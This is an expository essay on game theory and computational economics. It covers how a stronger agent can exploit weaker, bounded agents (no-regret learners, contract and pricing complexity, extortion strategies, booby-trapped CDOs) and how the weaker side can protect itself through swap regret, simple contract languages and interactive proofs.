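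In the ordinary bargain over 100, the stronger agent needs no clever scheme. She offers Bob 21 every day, he learns that accepting beats refusing, and she gets 79. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, a planner who repeats its best commitment gets at least its Stackelberg value, or arbitrarily close to that value, from any no-regret learner. Here that value is 79, and since Bob won't average less than 20, no scheme could bring her more than 80. Steering his learning is worthwhile only in games where her best commitment leaves some gains to Bob or unclaimed by either of them.

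### Up for 500 rounds, then Down

Deng and colleagues constructed such a game. Alice chooses the row, Bob chooses the column, and each cell lists her payoff first. The number ε is small and positive.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Alice would like to play Down while Bob plays Right. But if he knows that she is playing Down, he prefers Mid, and she loses 2. To make Right his best reply, she has to play Up at least half the time. She loses 2 whenever she plays Up and he plays Right, so she averages at most 0. If she plays Up nearly always, he chooses Left and she gets 0. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

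Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, and Bob always chooses the action that would have earned him the most so far. Alice plays Up for 500 rounds and Down for the other 500. The table shows what each action would have earned Bob in total.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What Bob does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | keeps playing Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | switches to Right |
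| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | the game ends |

Except in the first round, when all the totals are zero, Alice gets 0 in each of the 550 rounds in which Bob plays Left. She then gets 2 in each of the remaining 450, so she averages 0.9. With a smaller ε, Bob stops playing Left sooner and her average approaches 1. Alice loses nothing in the first 500 rounds, and they leave Mid with such a low total that it takes the rest of the game to recover.

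The same plan works against every mean-based learner, which is one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Exponential weights and several other standard methods are mean-based. When two totals are close, such a learner may play either action, so Alice's plan fails in some rounds, but the share of these rounds shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

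Bob earns 50 in the first half, loses it in the next 50 rounds, and then gets nothing. His total is 0, which is the most that any single action would have earned him, so he has no regret. Had he foreseen the switch, he could have played Left and then Mid for an average of 0.55. An equally capable Bob would also have had a threat of his own, because playing Mid in every round holds Alice to −2 whatever she does. He could offer to alternate between Mid and Right as long as she always plays Down. He would then average 0.5, and she would have good reason to agree because she would average 0 instead of −2.

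### Swap regret

Bob can see his mistake by looking only at the 450 rounds in which he played Right. Alice played Down in all of them, so Mid would have earned him 450. Swap regret counts losses of this kind. For each action the learner used, it measures how much the best replacement would have gained in the rounds where the learner used that action. Bob's ordinary regret in this game is 0, but his swap regret is 0.45 a round.

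A learner can keep its swap regret low by running a separate copy of an ordinary learning method for each of its actions and judging each action only by the rounds in which it was used. If Bob learns this way, he starts a fresh record when he moves from Left to Right. In that record Mid gains 1 every round, so he soon switches to it, and Alice's plan fails. With a handful of actions, this takes very little extra computation, so even a weak agent can do it.

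Deng and colleagues proved that no plan can give Alice a long-run average payoff above her Stackelberg value if Bob's swap regret vanishes. If Bob has no swap regret, each action he played was a best reply to the mix of moves Alice made in the rounds when he played it. She could have committed to that mix openly and obtained the same payoff, so her average over those rounds can't exceed her Stackelberg value. This is true for each of Bob's actions, so her average over the whole game can't exceed it either.

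When the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning already has this property. In zero-sum games, the planner can gain at most what the learner loses while learning (its regret), and *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that a good planner can collect all of it. The learner's regret per round shrinks over time, so the planner's gain per round does too.

The protection can take a long time to take effect when Bob has little at stake and Alice has a lot, because a small error by him can then gain her a lot. Hartline gives an example in which Alice gets 1 if Bob plays Left and nothing if he plays Right, while Bob gets nothing from Left and ε from Right. Alice can also make a move that gives both of them nothing. Her Stackelberg value is 0. But if ε is 0.01 and Bob still plays Left half the time, his swap regret is only 0.005 a round and she averages 0.5.

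Low swap regret limits Alice to what she could get by committing. In the bargain over 100 that is still 79, so Bob does not get a fair share either.

### Selling to a learning buyer

An agent with private information usually keeps some of the gains from a deal, even when the other side can commit. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. The paper cites evidence that most advertisers on Bing bid much as no-regret learners would.

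Suppose the item is worth $25 to Bob on half of all days, $50 on a quarter and $100 on a quarter. The average value is $50, but Alice can't see the day's value, and her best fixed price brings her only $25 a day. Instead, she tells Bob that he can bid $100 or nothing. A bid of $100 gets him the item, which is free for the first 600 days and costs $100 on each of the next 600.

Bob keeps a separate record for each of his three values. On $100 days, bidding never hurts him, so he always bids. On $50 days, he gains $50 each time in the first half and loses $50 each time in the second, so his record for bidding stays positive until the end and he keeps buying at twice what the item is worth to him. On $25 days, he gains $25 each time in the first half and then loses $75 each time, so he stops after day 800. Alice sells every day between days 600 and 800 and on half of the days after that, earning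 $20,000 in each period. Her revenue over all the days averages $33.33 a day.

Alice can take almost the full $50 by adding more options and staggering their free and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues proved this for every mean-based buyer and every distribution of values, and one auction design works for all of them. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several buyers.

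Without knowing the seller's plan, the buyer, Bob, can't tell on day 601 whether the high price is permanent or an anomaly, as Braverman and colleagues point out. But he has a clue in having learned to stop by day 800 on $25 days. If he had stopped then on $50 days too, he would have kept two thirds of what he had gained on them. Braverman and colleagues designed a learning rule that makes this comparison. It has no regret towards any fixed bid or towards playing as though the buyer's value were lower. The seller can do no better against this rule than the best fixed price.

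A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth, which rules out the bait of a free item for a $100 bid. This helps only in part, because Alice can demand $50 for the first third of the time, then lower the price to $25. On $100 days, Bob has such a good record with the $50 bid that he never switches to $25.

| How Bob learns | The most Alice can take per day |
|---|---|
| Also compares himself with how he plays at lower values | $25 |
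| Follows past totals, but never bids above his value | $29.17 |
| Follows past totals and considers every bid | almost $50 |

### Paying a learning worker

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues found a similar scheme for contracts in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024). Suppose Alice, an employer, can see whether a project succeeds but not how hard Bob, her worker, tried. Success is worth $120 to her. If Bob makes no effort, the project fails. Half effort costs him $20 and succeeds half the time, and full effort costs him $60 and always succeeds. With a fixed contract, Alice can pay $40 for each success and get half effort, or $80 and get full effort. Either way she averages $40 a project.

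She does better by paying slightly more than $80 for the first half of the projects and nothing for the rest. In the first half, Bob makes a full effort, gains about $20 a project, and leaves her about $40. Half effort would have earned him about as much, so both have good records when the payments stop. From then on, full effort loses him $60 a project and half effort only $20, so he switches to half effort. He continues because its record stays above zero until the last project, and Alice averages $60 a project without paying him. Over the whole period, she averages $50 a project and he ends up with about nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that when a project can only succeed or fail, a contract of this form is the best the employer can do against a mean-based worker.

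For a substantial range of projects, the scheme earns both sides more than the best fixed contract would, because the worker gains more in the generous early period than he loses in the unpaid period. A worker with no swap regret would block the scheme and, on these projects, end up worse off. So whether Bob benefits from being hard to steer depends on the game.

### What the planner has to know

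Alice has to time the switch, so she needs to know when the relationship will end. If the projects last longer than she expected, Bob's record for half effort falls below zero and he stops working. If they end early, she has paid the high wage without benefiting from it. Guruganesh and colleagues show that if the range of possible lengths is wide enough, no scheme can guarantee her even 1 percent more than the best fixed contract.

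She also needs to know Bob's payoffs. If she has to find his best replies by experiment, a mean-based Bob is hard to study because he responds to the whole history of play. To see how he responds to a new move, she has to play it until it dominates that history, so each test takes several times as long as the last. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which finding the Stackelberg strategy takes exponentially many rounds against one such learner, but only a moderate number against a learner with no swap regret, the same property that protects Bob from being steered.

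Even with full knowledge, Alice may be unable to compute the best plan. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), it is computationally hard to come within a fixed loss per round of the best plan against exponential weights, even if the planner can randomise. But as with commitments, Alice can gain without finding the best plan. The plans in the examples above have a single switch, and anyone who knows the game can find them by hand.

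If she isn't sure which rule Bob uses, she can fall back on her Stackelberg strategy, which *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) treats as the robust choice for a planner with advice about the learner's algorithm. The strategy's guarantee assumes she faces one learner at a time. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the planner gets less than her Stackelberg value.

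Sometimes the employer is the one who has to learn. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, considered an employer who doesn't know how workers will respond and can make payments depend on which of m outcomes occurs. In the worst case, her loss per round compared with the best contract shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(m + 1))

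apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring these and any constants, getting the loss down to a tenth of the stakes takes about a thousand rounds with two outcomes and a million with five. If she only considers linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of the project's value, the loss compared with the best of those shrinks as T^(−1/3), as *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) reports. A fine-grained contract can thus be worth less to Alice than a coarse one if she has to discover its terms by trial and error. She avoids this cost if she can read Bob's program.

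### Learning rules that resist steering

A learner might give up too much by insisting on no swap regret, as the worker can. But *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) shows that any learning rule that does better than a no-swap-regret rule against one planner does worse against another. A learner that will settle into any pattern of play consistent with ordinary no-regret often does worse than it needs to. Infinitely many no-regret rules can't be improved against one planner without doing worse against another, so Bob can't use this property alone to choose among them.

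Low swap regret protects a learner in games where each side just picks an action, but Hartline notes that it isn't enough in games with private information or several moves in sequence. Most bargains have one or both. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives a stronger condition, no profile swap regret, that rules out manipulation in a broad class of such games. Any learner that fails this condition would have done better against some planner by meeting it.

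Budgets cause a different problem. If Bob has $1,000 to spend on a month of auctions, he may spend it too early and miss low prices later, or save it and see prices rise. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that, for this reason, no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves. The paper instead seeks a learner that has low regret whenever the other side's behaviour is stable and that resists manipulation. It starts from calibration. If Bob's forecasts of Alice's moves are calibrated, she plays Down in about 70 percent of the rounds in which he gives Down a 70 percent chance. Without budgets, a learner that replies optimally to such forecasts has low swap regret. In the game with Up and Down, a calibrated Bob could not keep expecting a mixture of the two for 450 rounds while Alice played only Down.

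### Extortion

In the examples so far, Alice changes her behaviour partway through. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that she can also exploit a learner with a rule that never changes. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Alice looks only at the previous round:

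| Previous round | Chance that Alice cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

These probabilities force the long-run average payoffs, a for Alice and b for Bob, to satisfy

a − 1 = 3(b − 1)

whatever Bob does. Anything he gains above the 1 he would get from mutual defection comes with three times as much for her. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. He then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and she averages about 3.73, more than the 3 she would get if both always cooperated. If he always defects, both get 1. A longer memory doesn't help him, since any strategy that uses one has the same effect on her as some strategy that remembers a single round.

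Press and Dyson simulated a Bob who improves his strategy in small steps while Alice demands five times his gain. In every run he ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to her 3.94, but Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens.

Whether Alice can extort Bob depends on how he learns. A no-regret learner takes Alice's past moves as given, and against any fixed list of moves, defecting earns more than cooperating. If Bob learns this way, he learns to defect, and both players get 1 a round. He avoids extortion because he doesn't see that cooperating now makes Alice more cooperative later, but he earns 0.91 a round less than he would by cooperating. Extortion works on a learner that notices how Alice responds to him but doesn't consider why she responds that way.

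If Bob does ask, he can treat the rule as an ultimatum and refuse it by defecting. He then loses 0.91 a round and she loses 2.73, so she has more reason to end the dispute. Refusing can work only if she is watching and willing to change her rule. If she has set it running and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", Bob gains nothing by refusing. Her rule needs one round of memory and four numbers, so Bob could just as well use it on her. As with the automaton that alternated between cooperating and defecting, the side that adapts does worse.

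If both sides use such rules, neither gains. For example, if each player insists on twice the other's gain, both demands can be met only when neither gains anything. In the online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak replied that successful extortioners would spread and increasingly meet each other. In the same discussion, Dyson noted that an extortionate strategy won many of its matches in a simulated tournament but had a low total score.

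People sometimes give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have under mutual cooperation.

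## Proposals too complex for the weaker agent to evaluate

In most of the schemes so far, Bob knew what each outcome was worth to him, and Alice gained from his commitments or from how he learned. Alice can also achieve absolute exploitation, without making a threat or a false statement, by proposing a contract too complicated for Bob to evaluate.

Such contracts are easy to write. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes one that contains a 1,000-digit number. It pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. Alice made the number by multiplying two large primes, so she can price the contract about as well as she can forecast unemployment. Bob has to find the factors first. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 with pen and paper, but finding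 those two factors from 39,888,977 takes much longer. No ordinary computer could factor Alice's 1,000-digit number in a reasonable time.

The weaker agent can use this trick too. Bob could write the same contract on a phone, and Alice could not evaluate it even with a data centre. Whoever drafts the contract has the advantage. Extra computing power matters when the number is short enough for Alice to factor but too long for Bob, because then only she can evaluate the other agent's contracts.

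*Computational Extensive-Form Games* makes precise what Bob learns from a term he cannot decode. In one of its games, a player picks one of two options and seals the choice in an envelope. The other player guesses. The first player wins 1 from the second by opening the envelope to show that the guess was wrong, and otherwise loses 1. The players can replace the envelope with an encrypted message, which the first player later opens with a key. The encryption has to meet two conditions:

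- The message binds the sender, so no key can open it as the other option.
- The message hides the choice. Any efficient test gives almost the same results for both options, with a difference that shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length.

A guesser limited to efficient programs is right about half the time, just as with a real envelope, while an unbounded one always wins.

If Bob can't decrypt a term in a contract, he should assume that Alice chose it to benefit herself. Suppose a contract gives him 60 if an encrypted bit is one and 5 if it is zero, and Alice gets the rest. She prefers zero, so he should expect 5 and refuse, since he gets 20 without a deal. If he instead values the contract at 32.5, the average of the two payoffs, he will sign it and lose 15 compared with no deal.

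### Hiding bad loans

Arora and colleagues showed, in a paper whose first version appeared in 2010, that ordinary financial products can be too complex for the weaker agent to evaluate, just like hypothetical contracts about the factors of large numbers.

The 2011 summary of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* begins with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. A working car is worth $1,000, a fifth of all cars are worthless "lemons", and only the seller can tell them apart. A buyer will pay at most $800 for a random car. Owners of working cars then refuse to sell, so only lemons remain and nobody buys. Trade is possible only if buyers value a working car at least $200 more than its owner does, an amount called the lemon cost.

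Banks can reduce the lemon cost of loans by bundling them. Suppose a bank owns 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The buyer knows only that the default rate is between 10 and 15 percent, so the bundle is worth between $85 million and $90 million. The bank sells a claim to the first $80 million and keeps the rest, so it bears the first losses. If borrowers default independently, this claim is worth within $0.2 million of its maximum at either rate, so the bank's private knowledge hardly matters. This product is called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO).

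However, a large bank sells many CDOs and chooses which loans go into each. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of loans, such as mortgages from a particular region, and Alice knows that 50 of these classes are lemons, whose loans always default. To keep the arithmetic simple, all other loans default half the time. Alice sells 1,000 products, each containing 100 loans from different classes. A product pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default.

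If Alice spreads the 5,000 lemon loans evenly, each of the 1,000 products contains five and about 4 products fail. If she puts all 5,000 into 125 products, 40 in each, about 110 fail. Among 100 good loans, the number of defaults is rarely more than 10 away from 50, so a few dozen lemons are enough to push a product over its threshold. Arora and colleagues call the packed products a booby trap.

Bob can see which classes each product draws on, but he doesn't know which classes are lemons. He can draw a graph with a dot for every class and every product, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. In this graph, a trap is a set of classes and a set of products with more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call this a planted dense subgraph. To rule out a trap by brute force, Bob would have to examine every set of 50 classes, and there are about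 10^85 of them.

In an example this small, he can find the trap by comparing pairs of products, because two random products have about 10 classes in common and two trapped ones have about 36. In a much larger market, two trapped products may have no class in common, and the trap is only a slight excess of lines between two very large sets. Arora and colleagues assume that, for suitable sizes, no efficient algorithm can tell a graph with such a trap from a random one. Nobody has proved this, but it is consistent with the best algorithms known at the time, and cryptographers have proposed an encryption system based on a similar problem.

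The table shows how the lemon cost grows with the number of classes (N), products (M), loans per product (D) and lemon classes (about n), leaving out constants. The numbers are for 100,000 classes and 10,000 products with 10,000 loans each.

| What Alice sells | Bob can rule out a trap | Bob cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| Products that pay all or nothing | n × N/(M√D) = 0.1n | n × √(N/M) ≈ 3.2n |
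| CDOs that lose value gradually | n × N/(MD) = 0.001n | n × √(N/(MD)) ≈ 0.03n |

If Bob cannot detect traps, all-or-nothing products are worse for him than buying the loans directly. Ordinary CDOs still protect him, but about 30 times less well than if he could detect traps. Complexity hurts Bob most when Alice builds an all-or-nothing product out of other all-or-nothing products. His inability to detect traps then raises the lemon cost from close to zero to close to the product's entire value.

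In some versions of the model, Bob cannot prove that Alice tampered with the products even after they fail. This also makes the theory hard to test. Sellers' private knowledge may well have contributed to the losses in the 2008 financial crisis, but Arora and colleagues concede that researchers may not be able to tell from historical data how much of those losses came from computational limits.

### A buyer who knows his limits

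Bob loses this money only if he pays as though there were no trap. Arora and colleagues also consider a buyer who knows he can't detect a trap. This buyer assumes that any seller with many lemons has set one, and offers a price that reflects this. A seller with fewer lemons can show that she has fewer only by keeping a share of every product, which is less attractive to sellers whose products are bad.

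In the example, Alice needs cash and values a dollar of future loan payments at 90 cents. She has an average number of lemons, which make up a tenth of all classes. The losses below are percentages of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons. The same formulas give the share she sells.

| Case | Share Alice sells | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | 31% | 6.23% |
| CDOs, buyer can rule out a trap | 88% | 2.34% |
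| CDOs, buyer cannot | 6% | 8.54% |
| No sale | 0% | 9% |

Arora and colleagues chose the CDO values for illustration, so the exact percentages matter less than their order. Bob pays a fair price for what he buys. His weakness mainly hurts Alice, who can hardly sell anything because she cannot prove that her products are sound.

Alice could avoid this loss by building products in which she cannot hide a trap. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) proposes that sellers use a fixed, published pattern to determine which positions appear together in a product. Alice may put any loan in any position, but Bob can easily check that she has followed the pattern.

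Proving that an arbitrary graph has no dense part seems to be hard, but mathematicians can construct particular graphs, called expander graphs, that provably have none. Suppose there are 50 lemons and each loan appears in 100 products, so the lemons occupy 5,000 places. A good enough expander guarantees that at least 4,500 products contain exactly one lemon, wherever Alice puts them, so at most 500 of the places are in products with several lemons. Zuckerman's theorem implies that rearranging the lemons can change the total value of the tranche Bob buys by at most a tenth of the loss that 5,000 lemon places could cause.

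A random arrangement would usually work too, but Bob would have to trust Alice to make it honestly. Even if she had to derive it from the current time with a cryptographic function, she could try many different times, or rename the loans, until she found an arrangement that suited her.

Zuckerman's guarantee is still far from practical. For a million loans and a million products, with each loan in 100 products, his formulas give a useful bound only when there is a single lemon. The theorem also assumes that all good loans carry the same risk, and it does not cover products built from other products, which are the most vulnerable to traps.

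### Prices that only some buyers can read

A seller can profit from complexity even if no buyer overpays. In *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model* (1991; final version published 1993), Rubinstein considered a seller who wants some customers to stay away.

In a numerical version, Alice has ten potential buyers, and each wants one unit a day. The good is worth 40 to each buyer on half the days and 100 on the other half. Only Alice knows which kind of day it is. On low-value days her costs are zero. On high-value days the first four units cost her 60 each and each additional unit costs 200, so she wants to sell only a few. She has to announce her pricing policy in advance and serve everyone who accepts the day's price.

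If all the buyers are equally good at reading prices, either all of them buy or none do. Alice then does best by selling only on low-value days, at just under 40, which brings her an average of almost 200 a day.

Now suppose that seven of the buyers can apply only one cut-off, such as "buy if the price is below 50", while the other three can use two. Alice charges 99.90 on high-value days. On low-value days she usually charges 39, but one time in a hundred she charges 70. Anyone who buys at 70 loses 30, so the three buyers with two cut-offs refuse that price but accept 39 and 99.90. The other seven can't do this with one cut-off, so they do best by buying only at 39. Alice therefore sells just three units on high-value days, and her average profit rises to about 253 a day.

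Nobody pays more than the good is worth that day. The seven buyers miss some purchases, but each of these would have gained them only 10 cents. Almost all of Alice's extra profit comes from sales to the three sharper buyers, which she could not have made if everyone had bought.

In Rubinstein's other version, Alice splits the price into two parts. On high-value days she quotes 49.95 + 49.95. On low-value days she usually quotes 19.50 + 19.50, but occasionally she quotes one part of each. The weaker buyers can score each part separately and add the scores, but they can't compare the parts. The two matching pairs together contain the same parts in the same positions as the two mixed pairs, so their combined scores are equal. The buyers therefore can't accept both matching pairs and refuse both mixed ones.

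Rubinstein acknowledges that the model assumes these buyers are poor at reading prices but perfect at choosing a rule that allows for this weakness. If they overestimated their ability to read prices, some would buy at 70.

*Modeling the Economic Interaction of Agents with Diverse Abilities* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2003) studies prices that follow a pattern over time. If the prices repeat the sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is low and 1 is high, an agent that remembers the last three prices can always predict the next one. An agent that remembers just the last two can only guess, because low and high prices follow each pair equally often.

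Suppose Alice has two customers. Carol will pay up to 4 for the good and remembers three prices. Bob will pay up to 6 and remembers two. Each has to spend 3 on preparations before seeing the day's price. With a constant price, Alice does best to charge 3 and sell only to Bob. If she switches between 1 and 5 according to the pattern, Bob can't predict the day's price, so he expects to pay 3 on average and buys every day. Carol predicts the price and also buys on the cheap days, which raises Alice's average revenue from 3 to 3.5.

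Bob is no worse off than at the constant price. If he too could remember three prices, Alice would have no reason to use the pattern and would go back to charging him 3. His short memory therefore does not harm him, and he suffers neither absolute nor relative exploitation. Any estimate of what an equally capable agent would have received must account for how Alice would have treated that agent.

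In Piccione and Rubinstein's other market, a better memory does earn a profit. Two producers must each decide whether to hire a worker for 10 before they know the day's price, which is either 8 or 11 and follows the same kind of pattern. The producer who can't read the pattern expects an average price of 9.50 and stays out. The other produces only on days when the price is 11 and makes an average of 0.50 a day. If the two had equal abilities, neither would make a profit. The profit comes from the customer, so the weaker producer loses nothing here either.

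### Unexploitable by whom?

A bounded reasoner can be unexploitable in a precise sense. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, gives the best-known definition, called the logical induction criterion. Suppose Bob posts a price between 0 and 1 every day for each of a growing list of mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at his prices, while a separate process gradually publishes proofs.

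On any given day, many statements have not yet been proved or disproved, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values consistent with what has been proved so far. A trader exploits Bob if, over unlimited time, these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. Bob satisfies the criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit him.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can achieve this. But their method needs far more computing time than the traders it guards against, so it does not show how a weak agent could hold off a stronger one. It also gives no guarantee against traders outside the class. Suppose one statement each day says that the smaller prime factor of some very large number ends in 7. Such primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so Bob might price the statement at 0.25. If Alice can factor the number, she buys a share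 when the statement is true and sells one when it is false. She gains

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375

a day on average, for as long as Bob keeps trading.

"Exploit" has a much narrower meaning here than in bargaining. Under this criterion, a trader who takes 1,000 units from Bob in the first year and then stops has not exploited him, because the gain is limited. The criterion therefore gives Bob no protection if Alice meets him only once.

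*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, applies a similar idea to choices. Roughly, an agent must not keep overestimating what its choices will bring. If a simple rule for choosing keeps predicting more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing the rule unless its predictions prove too high. If Bob keeps signing contracts that bring him 5 each, he can't go on expecting more than 5. The rule "refuse" predicts 20, and refusing does bring him 20, so in the long run he has to do at least that well. Like no-regret learning, this protects him from lasting absolute exploitation when he can always refuse, but not from a single bad contract.

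### Undecidable contracts

One argument that Alice can always exploit Bob starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alice could write a contract that pays Bob 60 if a particular program eventually stops and 5 if it never does. No method evaluates every such contract correctly. According to the argument, Bob must therefore misjudge at least one, and Alice can exploit him by offering it.

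Bob can err by refusing a good contract as well as by signing a bad one. Suppose he signs only if he finds, within a fixed time, a proof that the contract will give him more than 20. If his proofs are sound and describe the contract correctly, he never signs one that leaves him worse off, but he refuses any contract he can't evaluate in that time. Turing's result implies that any rule that always reaches a decision and never accepts a bad contract must also refuse some good ones.

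Alice gains nothing by writing Bob's decision procedure into the contract. For example, the contract might pay him 5 if his program would sign it and 60 if it would refuse. Bob does not miss out on 60 by refusing, because no program could sign this contract and receive the 60.

Undecidability alone therefore does not lead to absolute exploitation, as long as Bob can refuse without Alice punishing him and loses nothing by checking.

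### What checking costs

*Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) models bargainers whose computing time is free but limited. Two delivery companies must each plan their routes, and could save mileage by pooling their vans and deliveries. They can't find the best plan, but their plans improve with computing time. Until a deadline, each company divides its computing time between its own plan, the other company's plan and a joint plan. One company then offers the other a share of the value of its joint plan. If the other refuses, each carries out its own plan.

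Time spent on the joint plan therefore weakens a company's position if the talks fail. Time spent on the other company's plan can also be worthwhile, because it helps predict what that company would accept. A much faster company could develop all three plans well, while a slow one has to choose which to work on.

Bob faces a similar choice when Alice sends him a complicated contract. Suppose his own plan will be worth 20 if he works on it until the deadline, but only 8 if he spends part of the time checking her contract. If he thinks the contract is worth 50 with probability p and is otherwise worthless, checking it is better than ignoring it when

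50p + 8(1 − p) > 20, which means p > 2/7

or about 29 percent. If the probability is lower, he should refuse the contract unread, even though it may be a good one.

Checking can also leave the weaker agent open to exploitation. The time he spends reading a contract lowers his no-deal payoff from 20 to 8, so he will then accept a contract worth 9. He ends up with 11 less than if Alice had never sent it, even though he evaluated it correctly. If he learns to expect this, he will stop reading her contracts, and they will both lose the honest deals as well. Signing only what he can evaluate is therefore safe only if evaluation does not reduce his no-deal payoff, or if he still insists on 20 afterwards.

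The computation needed to check a contract can grow very quickly as the contract becomes more complicated. According to *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, the difficulty of pricing options on other options can grow exponentially with the number of layers. As with the search for commitments, a much faster computer would then let Alice handle only a few more layers than Bob.

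Bob could save time by looking only a few stages ahead, but he would then reject some useful deals. Suppose a joint project costs him 10 in each of the first two stages and pays him 50 in the third. If he looks only two stages ahead, he sees a loss of 20 and refuses, although the project would earn him 30 overall. Alice can also exploit his short lookahead by offering a contract that pays him 10 in each of the first two stages and costs him 50 in the third. He sees a gain of 20, signs, and loses 30 overall. To be safe, he has to refuse any contract that binds him beyond the second stage, including the profitable joint project.

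## How a weaker agent can protect itself

Bob can protect himself from the first contract onwards by adopting a rule about what he will sign, whereas alarms for unfamiliar behaviour and learning rules with low swap regret protect him only if he deals with Alice many times. He can refuse any contract that binds him beyond the stages he can foresee, and he can be equally strict about the terms.

### Contracts in a simple language

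Suppose Bob publishes a short list of permitted terms and ignores every proposal that uses anything else. A contract may contain fixed payments and up to ten yes-or-no conditions, each about something he can observe himself. It may not refer to other contracts, to encrypted text or to the result of a computation. Ten conditions allow 1,024 combinations, so his program can work out what he would get in each. The program signs only if he gets more than 20 in every combination.

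This rules out the contracts about the factors of a 1,000-digit number and about a program that may never stop. Alice can't use her extra computing power to hide anything, since Bob has looked at every case. She can still offer him 21 in every case, or threaten him with sabotage, which doesn't require his signature.

The rule also makes Bob turn down good gambles. A contract that gives him 70 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise is worth 64 on average, but he refuses it because he might get only 10. He could judge contracts by their average instead, but then he would need probabilities from a source that Alice doesn't control. He also loses deals that nobody can express in simple terms, such as a delivery plan with thousands of routes.

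Alice can get around the rule by sending several contracts that are individually harmless. Suppose each of two contracts lets her book Bob's only van on a day of her choice, with a penalty of 50 if he can't supply it. If he signs both, she can book the van twice for the same day. Bob therefore has to check each new contract together with all those he has signed. Two contracts with ten conditions each allow about a million combinations, and six allow more than 10^18.

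### Proofs that come with the proposal

Bob can accept richer contracts if Alice shows him that they are good for him. Suppose a contract pays him 60 if he can fill exactly 100 hours on a machine with whole jobs, and 5 if he can't. His jobs last 13, 17, 22, 28, 31, 36 and 41 hours. On his own, he might have to check up to 128 selections of jobs, but if Alice attaches the note "28, 31, 41", he only has to add those three numbers. With 60 jobs there would be more than 10^18 selections, but he would still only have to add up the jobs she listed. He doesn't have to trust her, because if the note were wrong, the jobs wouldn't add up to 100 hours.

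A note like this shows that one good case exists. To learn what a contract is worth over all cases, Bob can use an interactive proof, in which he questions Alice and picks his questions at random. Take a contract with two conditions, x and y, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. It pays Bob

10 + 10x + 60xy

Alice claims that Bob's payments in the four possible cases add up to 120, an average of 30. Bob could easily check this himself, but the following method also works when there are too many cases to add up.

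1. Alice adds up the payments for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives 20 + 80x. Bob checks that x = 0 and x = 1 together give 20 + 100 = 120.
2. Bob picks a random number for x, say 7. It doesn't matter that 7 means neither yes nor no. Alice's formula gives 580.
3. Alice sends the payment for x = 7 with y left open, which is 80 + 420y. Bob checks that y = 0 and y = 1 together give 80 + 500 = 580.
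4. Bob picks a random number for y, say 4, for which Alice's new formula gives 1,760. He puts 7 and 4 into the contract itself and also gets 1,760.

If the true total were not 120, Alice would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if Bob picks from a million numbers, at most one of them would hide the lie. For any other number she has to defend another false total, and the last step exposes her. With 60 conditions, Bob needs 60 such rounds instead of 10^18 additions, and he misses a lie at most 60 times in a million. (This assumes that the formula never multiplies a condition by itself.)

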